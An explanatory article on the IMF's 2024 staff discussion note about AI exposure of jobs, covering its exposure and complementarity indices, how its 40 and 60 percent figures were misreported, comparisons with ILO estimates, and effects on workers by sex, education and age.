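# The IMF's 2024 note "Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work"

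## What is the IMF note on AI and the future of work?

*Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024), by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, is a research paper on how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect jobs and incomes around the world. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in financial trouble, published it on 14 January 2024. Its best-known result is that almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and about 60 percent in advanced economies, are exposed to AI. A job is "exposed" if AI applications overlap with the human abilities it requires. An exposed job may disappear, become more productive and better paid, or hardly change. The 40 percent is therefore not a forecast of job losses, though people have often repeated it as one.

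The note is by eight economists: Mauro Cazzaniga, Florence Jaumotte, Longji Li, Giovanni Melina, Augustus Panton, Carlo Pizzinelli, Emma Rockall and Marina Tavares. It is a staff discussion note, part of a series in which IMF staff publish policy research to invite comment and debate. The disclaimer on the cover states that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. *Gen-AI*, a set of slides from that March (Jaumotte 2024), repeats the disclaimer. The IMF has therefore not adopted the estimate as an official position, though its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, authorised the note's distribution, and its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, has quoted its figures since.

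Economists had been measuring jobs' exposure to AI for several years before the note. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) had built the index that the note uses, and Webb (2020) and Eloundou and others (2023) had also studied which American jobs AI could affect, including highly skilled ones. Most of this work covered only the United States, and much of it treated exposed tasks as replaceable. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023), however, had reviewed emerging markets and tried to distinguish assistance from replacement task by task. Cazzaniga and colleagues wanted to make that distinction for 142 countries, based on the whole context of a job, including its social and ethical aspects.

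### Exposure and complementarity

The note uses judges to illustrate why exposure to AI is not enough to determine whether a job is at risk. Judges are highly exposed because much of their work is reading and weighing text, which AI has become good at analysing. But few societies would currently let an AI hand down rulings without supervision, so a judge with an AI assistant will probably keep the job and get through more cases. Clerical workers are also very exposed but have no comparable protection, because an employer has little reason to insist that a person process forms if software can do it.

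"Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work" calls this second quality complementarity: how likely it is that an occupation's social, physical and skill context will keep a human in charge, so that AI assists the worker rather than replacing them. It sorts jobs into three groups. High-exposure jobs with high complementarity include those of surgeons, lawyers and judges, which combine heavy responsibility with a lot of personal contact. High-exposure jobs with low complementarity are at greater risk of displacement, and telemarketers are the "prime example". The third group has low exposure and includes workers as different as dishwashers and stage performers. An occupation's exposure and complementarity count as high or low relative to the median occupation.

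Complementarity only partly protects workers. Those in a high-complementarity job can still lose it if they lack the skills to use AI, or if their employer does not invest in it and falls behind a competitor. Employers may also need fewer workers if AI makes each one much more productive. The social reluctance to let AI replace judges could also fade. Cazzaniga and colleagues give the example of low-income countries with few trained doctors, where patients may find an AI consultation attractive because the alternative is no consultation.

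### The headline figures

The table gives averages for the IMF's three country groups as percentages of employment, except in the last column, which gives low-complementarity jobs as a percentage of all high-exposure jobs.

| Country group | All high-exposure jobs | High complementarity | Low complementarity | Low-complementarity share of high-exposure jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60 | 27 | 33 | 55 |
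| Emerging market economies | 40 | 16 | 24 | 60 |
| Low-income countries | 26 | 8 | 18 | 69 |

A larger share of jobs in rich countries is exposed to AI because more people there work in offices. In the United Kingdom, where almost 70 percent of employment is in high-exposure occupations, managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up much of the workforce. In India, where the share is 26 percent, most people work in crafts, farming or low-skilled manual jobs. Countries within the same income group also differ widely. Low-complementarity jobs make up from 1.4 to 33 percent of employment in individual low-income countries, and from about 26 to 46 percent in advanced economies.

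The last column matters because the most quoted claim about the note, after the 40 percent figure, is that about half of the exposed jobs are at risk. Cazzaniga and colleagues wrote this about advanced economies, where it is roughly right (33 of 60). Half is too low for the other two groups, where the share is 60 percent in emerging market economies and about 69 percent in low-income countries. Applying "half" to low-income countries would put 13 percent of employment in the riskier group, when the actual figure is 18 percent. The share for the whole world must be between 55 and 69 percent, however the three groups are weighted. Poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs exposed to AI, but AI might replace a larger part of those exposed jobs.

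The note also finds that women and college-educated workers are more exposed to AI than others but hold more of the jobs it is likely to assist, and that older workers who lose a job are less likely to find another within a year. In the note's simulations, wealth inequality rises in every scenario, while wage inequality can rise or fall. The note also scores countries on their readiness to adopt AI. Richer countries generally score higher, with Singapore, the United States and Denmark at the top. Its advice to governments centres on safety nets and retraining in all countries, with digital infrastructure and skills as the priority for less prepared ones.

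### The figures in public use, 2024 to 2026

Georgieva (2024) presented the results in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity*, a post on the IMF's blog the day the note was published. She wrote that almost 40 percent of global employment "is exposed to AI". She changed the wording slightly for advanced economies, where about 60 percent of jobs "may be impacted". She added that roughly half the exposed jobs may benefit, while the other half may see lower demand for labour, and "in the most extreme cases" some may disappear.

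Within a day, The Star in Malaysia had dropped the "may". Its headline, *Artificial intelligence will affect almost 40% of jobs, IMF says* (2024), presented the overlap between AI and human abilities as a prediction. Georgieva had also left it out in an interview with the news agency AFP, which the New Straits Times carried, saying that advanced economies and some emerging markets "are going to see 60 percent of their jobs impacted". AFP added that half of the jobs impacted by AI would be negatively affected, without mentioning that this figure was for advanced economies.

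Like some journalists, the IMF (2024) applied the "half" too broadly. Its slides for a webinar that May listed the exposed shares for all three country groups, 60, 40 and 26 percent, and then stated that AI may negatively affect "half of these jobs". The summary in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Gen-AI*, on an EU website for digital skills, makes a different mistake, stating that lower-skilled occupations are much more likely to feel AI's effects. This is close to the reverse of the note's finding on exposure, which rises with education in every country the note examines in detail. The writer may have been thinking of a separate finding, that workers without a college education move less easily into the jobs AI is likely to assist.

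Two years later, Georgieva used much stronger language. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2026, as Arise News quoted her, she said the IMF expected 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, and 40 percent globally, to be "affected by AI, either enhanced or eliminated or transformed". She compared this to a tsunami hitting the labour market. The figures were the same as in 2024, but their meaning had changed in two ways. She expected the effect "over the next years", whereas the note attaches no date to exposure and describes the pace of adoption as difficult to foresee. Her list also omits the possibility that an exposed job changes little, for instance because the employer never adopts AI.

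A list like "enhanced or eliminated or transformed" is also easy to shorten, and people tend to keep the alarming part. Fortune first reported that AI was likely to "impact" these shares of jobs, and explained that roughly half of the exposed workers could benefit. A day later, another Fortune article (2026) said AI had the potential to "transform or eliminate" 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent globally. That sentence left out the enhanced jobs, though the article was about how gains at the top might lift low-wage workers.

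Georgieva used the tsunami comparison again in October 2026, at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. "It is a slow-moving tsunami, but [a] tsunami nonetheless", she said on 12 October, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). According to a summary line in Geo News' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026), the tsunami was "expected to affect 40% of jobs". Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*, wrote that around 40 percent of jobs worldwide "will be augmented, downgraded, or eliminated". But Fore also quotes Georgieva calling it a myth that AI is shrinking demand for people. She said AI is currently shifting that demand, though this might not hold in the future.

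The most obvious error was in the Nigerian newspaper Daily Trust's coverage of the same panel, which readers outside Nigeria could find on allAfrica as *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs* (2026). The headline applies the figure for advanced economies to the whole world, which raises the global estimate by half. The article's first sentence gives the global figure as 40 percent, and three paragraphs later the article gives 60 percent as the figure for advanced economies.

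According to the same article, Georgieva gave 23 percent for low-income countries. The note's figure is 26 percent, which she used herself in January 2024, both on the blog and with AFP. The source of the 23 is unclear. Reports of her remarks at Davos in January 2026 already disagreed. The Free Press Journal's *A Tsunami Is Hitting Labour Market With AI* has her saying 20 to 26 percent, while iTiger's *At Davos, IMF Chief Georgieva*, from an investors' news feed, has 25 to 26. Someone may have turned the range of 20 to 26 into its midpoint, 23, or the reporter may have misheard. The 23 could also be a new estimate, since Fore credits the 40 percent to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2026 and not to the 2024 note. Little evidence supports any of these explanations, and 26 remains the figure with a published method.

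The reason allAfrica gives for the lower number is another reason for doubt. Georgieva reportedly said that exposure is lower in poor countries because they are adopting AI more slowly. But the 2024 measure by Cazzaniga and colleagues does not include the speed of adoption. Poor countries score lower because of the kinds of jobs people have there. If every firm in a low-income country bought AI software tomorrow, the country's exposure score would not change. Either the 23 percent measures something else, or the explanation was attached to the wrong number.

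In writing, Georgieva returned to the original term, "exposed". In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, a blog post of 15 October that links to the 2024 note, Georgieva (2026) stated that roughly 40 percent of jobs globally "are exposed to AI", rising to about 60 percent in advanced economies. She gave no figure for low-income countries. On employment, she wrote that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market", but that the nature of work was changing and the change would probably speed up. This is consistent with the 40 percent figure if it is read as the note defines exposure, rather than as a count of jobs already being affected, because a job can overlap with what AI does for years before an employer acts on it.

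Accounts of newer IMF figures have begun to differ in the same way. On 12 October, according to allAfrica, Georgieva cited an IMF study of the United States in which about 10 percent of jobs already required advanced AI skills. Four days later, on another panel in Bangkok, she cited what was apparently the same study. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reported the result as about 10 percent of jobs that "might be transformed or newly created". In both articles, Georgieva called the net effect on employment positive but worried about how poorly many of the new jobs pay.

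## How were the 40 and 60 percent figures calculated, and what do they mean?

Cazzaniga and colleagues scored each occupation's exposure to AI, labelled the upper half of occupations high-exposure, and calculated the share of each country's workers in those occupations. Most of the method comes from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), an IMF working paper that five of the note's eight authors had published three months earlier.

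### The exposure score

The score is the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) of Felten, Raj and Seamans. It links 10 applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. People on a crowdsourcing website rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension has a rating of 0.89 for translation but 0.37 for image recognition. An ability's exposure to AI, written A below, is the sum of its ten ratings.

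Jobs need these abilities to different degrees, so the index weights each ability by its prevalence in the occupation (L) and its importance there (I). Both weights come from O*NET, a US government database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations. For occupation i, with j standing for each ability in turn:

$$\text{AIOE}_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j \, L_{ji} \, I_{ji}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{ji} \, I_{ji}}$$

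A job's exposure score is a weighted average of the exposures of the abilities it uses. Suppose a job used only two abilities, one with an exposure of 6 and a combined weight of 3, and the other with an exposure of 2 and a combined weight of 1. Its score would be (6 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 4 = 5. Researchers often rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.

All ten applications count equally in the sum. They include abstract strategy games and real-time video games, according to *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates* (Hurulle and Ekanayake, 2026), a review of such measures. Playing video games therefore counts as much as language modelling, the technology behind chatbots, although far more employers have a use for a chatbot. This may not distort the ranking much, because Pizzinelli and colleagues found that a later version of the index, limited to language models, correlates positively with other common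 measures, as the original does.

### The complementarity score

Pizzinelli and colleagues built the complementarity index, θ, to separate the exposed jobs that AI might assist from those it might replace. O*NET scores each occupation from 0 to 100 on 57 "work contexts", the physical and social conditions of the job. The researchers picked 11 of these and added O*NET's five-step scale of education and training, multiplied by 20 to make it comparable. They grouped these measures into six components.

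| Component | What goes into it | Why it might keep a human in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions, public speaking | People may want to deal with a person |
| Responsibility | Responsibility for outcomes and for others' health | Someone has to be accountable |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work, closeness to other people | AI would need advanced and costly machinery |
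| Criticality | Consequences of errors, freedom and frequency of decisions | Society may want human judgement where mistakes are serious |
| Routine | Low automation so far, unstructured work | The work is hard to reduce to rules |
| Skills | Education and training required | Long training leaves room to teach the use of AI |

θ is the plain average of the six components, divided by 100. It runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar AIOE scores but are on opposite sides of that median.

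Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the contexts using their own judgement, and the choice affects the results. Across occupations, θ has a weak positive correlation with AIOE (0.17), so exposed jobs tend to be slightly better protected than others. The correlation turned negative (−0.21) when the economists left out the skills component, and rose to 0.41 when they left out physical conditions. Exposed jobs are therefore better protected only if education counts as a form of protection. The economists admit that the argument for counting it applies mainly to future workers, who could learn to use AI during their training, but add that people in these occupations also tend to retrain throughout their careers.

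They also point out that without the skills component, professionals would be the only broad group to move far in the ranking. That is reassuring about the other groups, but professionals make up nearly 30 percent of workers in the United Kingdom, and much of the note's good news for rich countries is about them.

### Combining the two scores

Pizzinelli and colleagues also put exposure and complementarity into a single number, the complementarity-adjusted score or C-AIOE. A higher value means a greater risk of replacement:

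$$\text{C-AIOE}_i = \text{AIOE}_i \times \bigl(1 - (\theta_i - \theta_{\min})\bigr)$$

Here θmin is the lowest value of any occupation, 0.31. Take three jobs that all have an AIOE of 0.80. If the first has a θ of 0.31, the bracket equals 1 and its score stays at 0.80. A job with the median θ of 0.58 falls to 0.58, and one with the maximum of 0.78 falls to 0.42. (The note's annex prints the formula with a bracket missing, as 1 − θ − θmin. Calculated that way, the least protected job would fall to 0.30 and the most protected would have a negative score, so this is clearly a misprint.)

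To allow for societies becoming more willing to let AI work unsupervised, the 2023 paper multiplies the term (θ − θmin) by a weight, w. The weight ranges from 0, where complementarity is ignored, to 1, where it counts in full. With w = 0.5, the best protected of the three jobs scores 0.61 instead of 0.42.

The choice of w affects comparisons between countries. At full weight (w = 1), the UK and the US, the paper's two advanced economies, have almost the same exposure as Brazil, Colombia and South Africa, because so many of their exposed jobs are also protected. India's exposure remains lower because so many of its people work in farming. At w = 0.5, the gaps between the advanced economies and most of the emerging markets remain substantial.

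None of this affects the headline figures, which depend only on whether an occupation's AIOE and θ are above or below their medians. Changing w alters the C-AIOE but neither of those values. If courts began to accept AI judges, lowering w to reflect this would raise judges' C-AIOE, but they would still be in the note's group of jobs that AI is likely to assist.

### From occupations to countries

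The O*NET scores use American occupation codes, so Pizzinelli and colleagues converted them to the international classification that most statistical offices use. Where several American occupations correspond to one international category, they took the simple average of the scores.

This may explain a contradiction about surgeons. The 2023 paper puts them in the low-exposure group, while the note lists them with lawyers and judges as high-exposure. Hurulle and Ekanayake show that the international classification groups orthopaedic surgeons with all other specialist doctors. If the average specialist is above the median exposure, the conversion alone would make surgeons high-exposure. Cazzaniga and colleagues do not comment on the difference. An occupation can apparently change groups for reasons unrelated to AI, though surgeons are too few to affect the totals.

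Cazzaniga and colleagues took their employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour. They report covering 142 countries, but their annex lists 125 for the chart of headline shares: 32 advanced economies, 56 emerging markets and 37 low-income countries. The data for these countries sort workers into broad occupational groups. Only the six countries that the note examines in detail have a finer breakdown, with 130 groups for India and 436 for each of the other five.

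Finally, they averaged the countries' shares, weighting each by the country's working-age population. The 40 percent is therefore an average of national percentages, not the exposed share of all the world's jobs. The two would differ somewhat if the share of working-age people with a job varied with exposure from country to country.

### What does 40 percent mean?

The biggest problem is that the cut-off is the median across occupations, regardless of how many people work in each, so about half of all occupations are high-exposure by definition. The share of *workers* in those occupations can differ from half because some occupations employ far more people than others. Farming, for example, is a low-exposure occupation that employs a great many people in poor countries.

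The 40 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how capable AI is. If AI became twice as good at every ability, every occupation's score would double, and so would the median. The same occupations would be above the median, so the figure would still be 40 percent. A technology that could barely help with any job would produce the same figure as one that could do every job, as long as the occupations ranked in the same order for both.

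The median is also an arbitrary cut-off, and a different one would have given a very different headline figure. Using American occupation codes, Pizzinelli and colleagues found that 54.6 percent of employment was in occupations above the median AI occupational exposure (AIOE) score, 26.0 percent was in those above the 75th percentile, and 6.9 percent was in those above the 90th.

Pizzinelli and colleagues had written that the AIOE is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the total number of exposed workers, and that attempting an absolute estimate "would not be prudent at this stage". Three months later, five of them co-wrote the IMF note, whose summary gave a headline figure. The note's main text includes the caveat that the measures and thresholds are only relative, but the summary, which far more people read, leaves it out.

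Cazzaniga and colleagues defend the categories on the grounds that they show broad differences between occupations, and through them between countries and groups of workers. This is a good reason to use the categories for comparisons. In the 2023 paper, the UK has the largest share of workers in exposed occupations and India the smallest, whether the cut-off is the median or the 80th percentile. About 40 percent of British workers are in occupations above the 80th percentile, compared with less than 15 percent in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. So it is fair to conclude from the note that British workers are more exposed than Brazilian ones. But the defence does not support the note's 40 percent figure as a number in its own right. That figure can mean at most that about 40 percent of workers are in the half of occupations that overlap most with AI.

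### Other assumptions

Even the comparisons assume that people with the same job title do much the same work everywhere. Pizzinelli and colleagues argue that the classification already allows for large differences in equipment, since someone in a factory with very little machinery would count as a labourer rather than a machine operator. Hurulle and Ekanayake are more doubtful, and think the assumption is easier to defend for software engineers than for farmers, whose work depends on local soil, climate and technology.

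In the ILO working paper *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) tested the assumption with skills surveys from 46 countries. They found that workers in developing countries do substantially less non-routine analytical work, such as reading and problem-solving, even in highly exposed occupations. When they adjusted for this, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the exposure ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. The note's 26 percent for low-income countries is therefore probably too high relative to its figure for advanced economies. It is hard to tell by how much, because for many of the poorer countries the researchers had to infer what people do at work from their answers about computer use.

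Another assumption is that the tasks in each occupation stay the same. Cazzaniga and colleagues say this makes their results more relevant to the short and medium term. ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief on exposure measures, gives the example of typewriter mechanics. Their skills were no longer needed once offices switched to computers, even though nobody had built a robot to repair typewriters. An index of which tasks a machine can do would have rated the mechanics as safe and missed the new jobs that computers created.

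The AIOE is also limited to "narrow" AI, meaning software that finds patterns in data and makes predictions. This includes chatbots and image generators, but not software that thinks and acts autonomously in combination with robots. Felten, Raj and Seamans published the index in 2021, before today's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hurulle and Ekanayake cite an estimate by Dominski and Lee (2025) that language models could do about 50 percent of a customer service representative's tasks in late 2022, and about 80 percent two years later. As explained above, the note's figures would not change if AI had improved equally in every occupation. But AI has improved more at some things than others, so the ranking of occupations may be out of date.

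The index also does not measure costs. A firm that could automate a task may find it cheaper to keep paying someone to do it, especially where wages are low. An MIT study by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) examined which tasks would be cost-effective to automate with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The ILO brief cites the study as evidence that cost will affect how widely firms adopt AI. Low wages are one more reason to expect the exposed jobs in poor countries to change more slowly than one might infer from the note's percentages.

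Workers in exposed jobs may also lack access to AI. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler estimate that 12 percent of jobs in Mali are exposed to generative AI, but only about a tenth of the people in those jobs have internet access. That leaves 1.2 percent of Malian workers with both an exposed job and internet access.

### Why are the ILO's estimates lower?

The ILO has published several estimates, all well below the IMF's. The table compares them as percentages of employment. The country groups differ slightly, because the ILO uses the World Bank's income categories.

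| Estimate | Richest countries | Poorest countries | What counts as exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF note, 2024 | 60 | 26 | Occupation above the median AIOE |
| ILO, 2023 method | 5.5 automation, 13.4 augmentation | 0.4 automation, 10.4 augmentation | Occupation with mostly automatable tasks, or with a mixture |
| ILO, 2025 index | 34 | 11 | Occupation in any of four grades of exposure |
| ILO, 2026 paper | 32 | 15 | Same index, with new employment data |

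The ILO's first study dates from 2023, and the figures here are from the journal version, *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, to rate how far generative AI could automate each task in 436 occupations. They classified an occupation as open to automation if its tasks had high scores with little variation. They used the term augmentation for occupations where the average score was low but the scores varied widely, because they expected AI to take over some tasks and leave the worker with the rest.

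The 2025 update replaced these two categories with four grades of exposure. It used nearly 30,000 task descriptions from Poland, a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviews and AI models. According to the summary by Párraga Pérez (2025) in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, about 25 percent of the world's workers had jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent were in the highest grade. The ILO's researchers concluded that "few jobs consist of tasks that are fully automatable with current AI technology" (quoted in UN News, 2025).

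The gap between 25 and 40 percent exists mainly because the ILO looks at what AI can do with an occupation's own tasks, rather than at how the occupation ranks among others. Its method doesn't require half of all occupations to be exposed, and its total can rise as AI improves. The ILO also covers only generative AI, while the AIOE includes older applications. The ILO's figures may still be wrong, because both of its indices rely partly on AI models' ratings of what AI can do, and its own brief warns that these ratings may be too high. The rise from the 2023 estimates to those of 2025 also can't be used to measure AI's progress, because the categories changed as well.

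The choice of index matters too. In the ILO brief, the correlations between seven measures of exposure and wages range from −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates of computerisation, which pointed mainly to low-paid work, to 0.54 for the index of Felten, Raj and Seamans. The IMF economists used the latter, which links exposure most strongly to high pay. This probably contributes to the high figure for rich countries, which have more well-paid office jobs.

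The IMF and the ILO nevertheless agree fairly well on how much more exposed rich countries are than poor ones. The rich group's exposure is 2.3 times the poor group's in the IMF note, 3.1 times in the ILO's 2025 figures and 2.1 times in its 2026 paper. This is a reason to rely on the note's comparisons rather than its totals.

The IMF note and the ILO's 2023 method differ on where AI is more likely to replace workers than to assist them. In the IMF note, jobs at greater risk of replacement make up 55 percent of exposed employment in advanced economies and 69 percent in low-income countries. The ILO's method gives the opposite pattern. Of the jobs it classifies as open to either automation or augmentation, the automation group makes up 29 percent in rich countries and 4 percent in poor ones.

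The two organisations' findings seem to differ because they mean different things by a job that AI will assist. The IMF economists typically mean a professional or managerial job with long training and heavy responsibility, and poor countries have few of these. The ILO can mean any job in which AI could do some of the tasks but not others. In the 2026 paper this includes shop assistants and drivers, who are common in poor countries. A shop assistant in Guinea-Bissau might find AI useful for keeping track of stock, but only 4.3 percent of shop assistants there have internet access. Until there is better evidence about how AI affects such jobs, the note's finding that exposed workers in poor countries face a greater risk of replacement is much less certain than its finding that a smaller share of workers there are exposed.

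## Which workers did the note expect to gain or lose?

Pizzinelli and colleagues used exposure scores to compare workers by sex, education, age and earnings within each of six countries: the United States, the UK, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa. Their data came from national surveys of people aged 16 to 64, including the self-employed and those without formal contracts. The surveys date from 2018 to 2022, so they show where people worked before chatbots were in common use.

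### Sex, education and earnings

In five of the six countries, women are more likely than men to have a high-exposure job. In the US, 68 percent of women and 51 percent of men have one, and in Brazil the figures are 52 and 32 percent. Men do more of the manual work, which has low exposure, while more women work in services and shops. India is the exception, with 24 percent of women and 28 percent of men in high-exposure jobs, because so many Indian women work in farming and low-skilled manual jobs.

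Cazzaniga and colleagues conclude that women are also "more likely to benefit" from AI. This is mainly because fewer women than men have jobs that AI barely affects, which also makes women more likely to lose. They find that women's exposed jobs divide about equally between high and low complementarity, so women have more of the jobs that AI may assist and more of those it may replace. A larger share of women than men are professionals, but women also do more of the clerical work, which has the highest average risk of replacement of any broad occupational group. Men hold more of the managerial jobs, where complementarity is highest.

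Education makes a bigger difference. In most of the six countries, about 90 percent of graduates have high-exposure jobs, compared with less than 20 percent of people who did not finish high school. The UK is an exception, with 40 percent of its least educated workers in such jobs. Most of the gap is in high-complementarity jobs, which AI is likely to assist. In the UK, over 50 percent of graduates have these jobs, compared with 17 percent of the least educated, while 36 percent of graduates and 26 percent of the least educated have low-complementarity jobs.

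The table shows a similar pattern for Brazil and the UK in the 2010s. Its figures are percentages of each group, calculated here from employment data in *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility* (Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that followed the note.

| Group | Low exposure | High exposure, low complementarity | High exposure, high complementarity |
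|---|---|---|---|
| UK graduates | 12 | 34 | 54 |
| UK non-graduates | 46 | 30 | 24 |
| Brazilian graduates | 15 | 29 | 56 |
| Brazilian non-graduates | 70 | 19 | 11 |

In the UK and Brazil, graduates are slightly more likely than others to have a job the note considers vulnerable, and far more likely to have one that AI may improve. The note rightly says that AI, unlike earlier automation, reaches highly skilled work. But because there are many more non-graduates in both countries, they still hold most of the vulnerable, low-complementarity jobs, about 60 percent in the UK and 76 percent in Brazil.

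Pizzinelli and colleagues also divided workers into ten equal groups by pay. The share in low-complementarity jobs is similar across the groups, whereas earlier waves of automation mostly threatened middle earners. High-complementarity jobs are concentrated among the best paid, especially in the emerging markets. In the UK, the top four groups have roughly equal shares of them. If the classification is right, the risk of replacement is spread fairly evenly, but high earners would get most of the gains.

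High-complementarity jobs tend to be better paid partly because the index counts long training and heavy responsibility as protection, and employers tend to pay more for both. The even spread of low-complementarity jobs across pay levels is more surprising, since exposure rises with pay.

### Changing jobs in Brazil and the UK

A clerk whose job disappears could still do well by moving into one that AI assists. To see how often people had made such moves, Cazzaniga and colleagues used labour force surveys from Brazil and the UK, which interview the same households every quarter for five quarters, so they could follow each worker for a year. Brazil's survey identifies households but not the people in them, so the economists matched individuals across interviews by their characteristics. The working paper's data end in 2019, so generative AI played no part in the moves it describes.

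In Brazil, an average of 43.7 percent of graduates changed occupation within a year, compared with 38 percent of other workers. In the UK, the rates were 29.8 and 27 percent. These rates look very high, and most of the changes did not involve a new employer. In the working paper, Cazzaniga and colleagues found that 11.9 percent of British workers changed occupation in an average quarter, but only 1.2 percent changed both occupation and employer. The figures for Brazil were 34 and 1.6 percent. Many of the changes within the same employer may have been promotions, or the survey may have coded the same job differently in two interviews.

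To check the second possibility, the economists repeated the calculation with broader occupational groups, where such errors should matter less, and Brazil still had more changes than the UK. This supports the comparison between the countries but doesn't show that the rates are right. If a third of Brazilian workers really changed occupation every quarter, far more than 39 percent, the average for all workers, should have a different occupation after a year. The gap is possible only if many people return to their earlier occupation, the same people keep moving, or some of the recorded changes aren't real.

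More than a third of the graduates who left a low-complementarity occupation went to a high-complementarity one. In Brazil, according to the working paper, about 40 percent did, another 10 percent went to low-exposure work, and the remaining half went to a different low-complementarity occupation. People without a degree moved to high-complementarity occupations less often. Those in Brazil were also much more likely than those in Britain to end up in low-exposure jobs, which usually pay less.

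The surveys don't show that 40 percent of displaced graduates would find better jobs. The people surveyed left their jobs for reasons other than a new technology reducing demand for their whole occupation, a limitation the working paper acknowledges. If AI replaced clerks in many firms at once, far more of them would compete for the same high-complementarity jobs, and employers might prefer applicants who already had the right experience.

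The working paper's estimates imply that Brazilians who moved from a low- to a high-complementarity occupation had about 7 percent more growth in hourly pay over the year than those who stayed. In the UK the difference was only 1 or 2 percent, which could be due to chance because the British sample was small. Brazilians who moved from low-complementarity to low-exposure work lost about 1 percent relative to those who stayed.

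Unemployment hurt workers more. Those who had been out of work between two jobs had about 11 percent less pay growth in the UK, and about 3 percent less in Brazil, after allowing for the type of move. Unemployment also made Brazilians more likely to lose the protection of a formal contract. Fewer than 20 percent of formal workers who moved straight to another occupation went into informal work, compared with typically 30 to 40 percent of those who had spent three months unemployed. This matters for AI because people whose jobs disappear often can't find another job before they leave, as people who choose to change jobs usually can.

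The working paper also calculated how different outcomes would change the average lifetime earnings of someone just starting work. In the worst case, all low-complementarity jobs vanish, and people are unemployed and unpaid for the years they would have spent in them. Lifetime earnings then fall by between 24 percent (for British graduates) and 34 percent (for Brazilians without a degree). If everyone finds low-exposure work instead, the loss is 2 to 7 percent.

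In a milder case, 20 percent of low-complementarity jobs disappear. Half of the workers who lose them become permanently unemployed, and the rest find new jobs in proportions that reflect past moves. Earnings fall by 2.2 to 3.1 percent. If pay in high-complementarity jobs also rises by 10 percent, the losses become gains, of 5 percent for British graduates but only 1 percent for Brazilians without a degree. The calculation is only an illustration and ignores any effect on wages in other jobs. In this calculation, earnings depend much more on whether displaced workers find a job than on which job they find.

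### Older and younger workers

The note's summary warns that older workers "may be more vulnerable" to AI, though not because their jobs are more exposed. Cazzaniga and colleagues found no common age pattern in exposure across the six countries, because age groups also differ in other ways. For example, younger people in the UK and the US are more likely to have degrees, while in emerging markets more of the younger workers are women. Pizzinelli and colleagues noticed that the youngest workers tend to be less exposed than people in mid-career. But young people's exposed jobs are less likely to be high-complementarity ones, so the young are worse placed on this measure.

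The concern about older workers comes from what happened to people who lost their jobs in the past. Among workers in Brazil and the UK who had recently become unemployed, those aged 55 or over were less likely than younger workers to have a job a year later. Older people who had lost high-complementarity jobs were also less likely than those aged 35 to 55 to return to the same kind of work.

Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest several reasons why older workers struggle to find new jobs, including outdated skills, family ties to a place, reluctance to accept lower pay and prejudice among employers. They did not test which of these mattered. Some of the older workers counted as not re-employed may have retired, because the measure includes anyone without a job a year later. The note cites Finnish research in which older workers in occupations exposed to digital technology left employment more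 often when they could draw unemployment benefits until retirement. The evidence gives good reason to expect that an older person who loses a job to AI will struggle to find another, but it does not show that older people are more likely to lose their jobs to AI.

The note also found that college-educated workers in both countries often move from low- to high-complementarity jobs in their twenties and thirties, and that most have settled by their late thirties. Junior clerical jobs may therefore be "stepping stones" to senior ones. If employers used AI to do the junior work, young graduates could have trouble starting careers in which AI would otherwise help them later.

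This part of the analysis compares people of different ages at about the same time, rather than following the same people from 22 to 40. Some of the difference between age groups could therefore come from changes in education or the economy since the older workers started out. But the shorter surveys also show young graduates moving up, which supports the idea.

The note also suggests that young people may benefit from AI by learning faster. It cites a 2023 study of customer support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity most among the least experienced and barely helped the experts. But only young people who get hired would benefit, and employers could respond to more productive beginners by hiring either more or fewer of them.

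### Have the losses fallen where the note expected?

Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), four of whom co-wrote the 2024 note, returned to its categories in another IMF staff discussion note, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*. They studied how employment changed in parts of the United States where employers began asking for AI skills. They used online job advertisements to find skills that had been rare or unknown in the early 2010s, and had an AI model pick out the ones related to AI. They then used data from 2013 to 2023 to compare employment in areas where these skills had appeared with employment in areas where they had not yet.

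Five years after AI skills appeared in job advertisements, employment in high-exposure, low-complementarity occupations was 6.3 percent lower for each additional percentage point of advertisements that asked for them. The share of advertisements asking for AI skills rose by 0.57 percentage points, which gives the note's main estimate of 3.6 percent lower employment. The effect in high-complementarity occupations was not statistically significant. Demand for AI skills had not raised overall employment, although demand for other new skills had.

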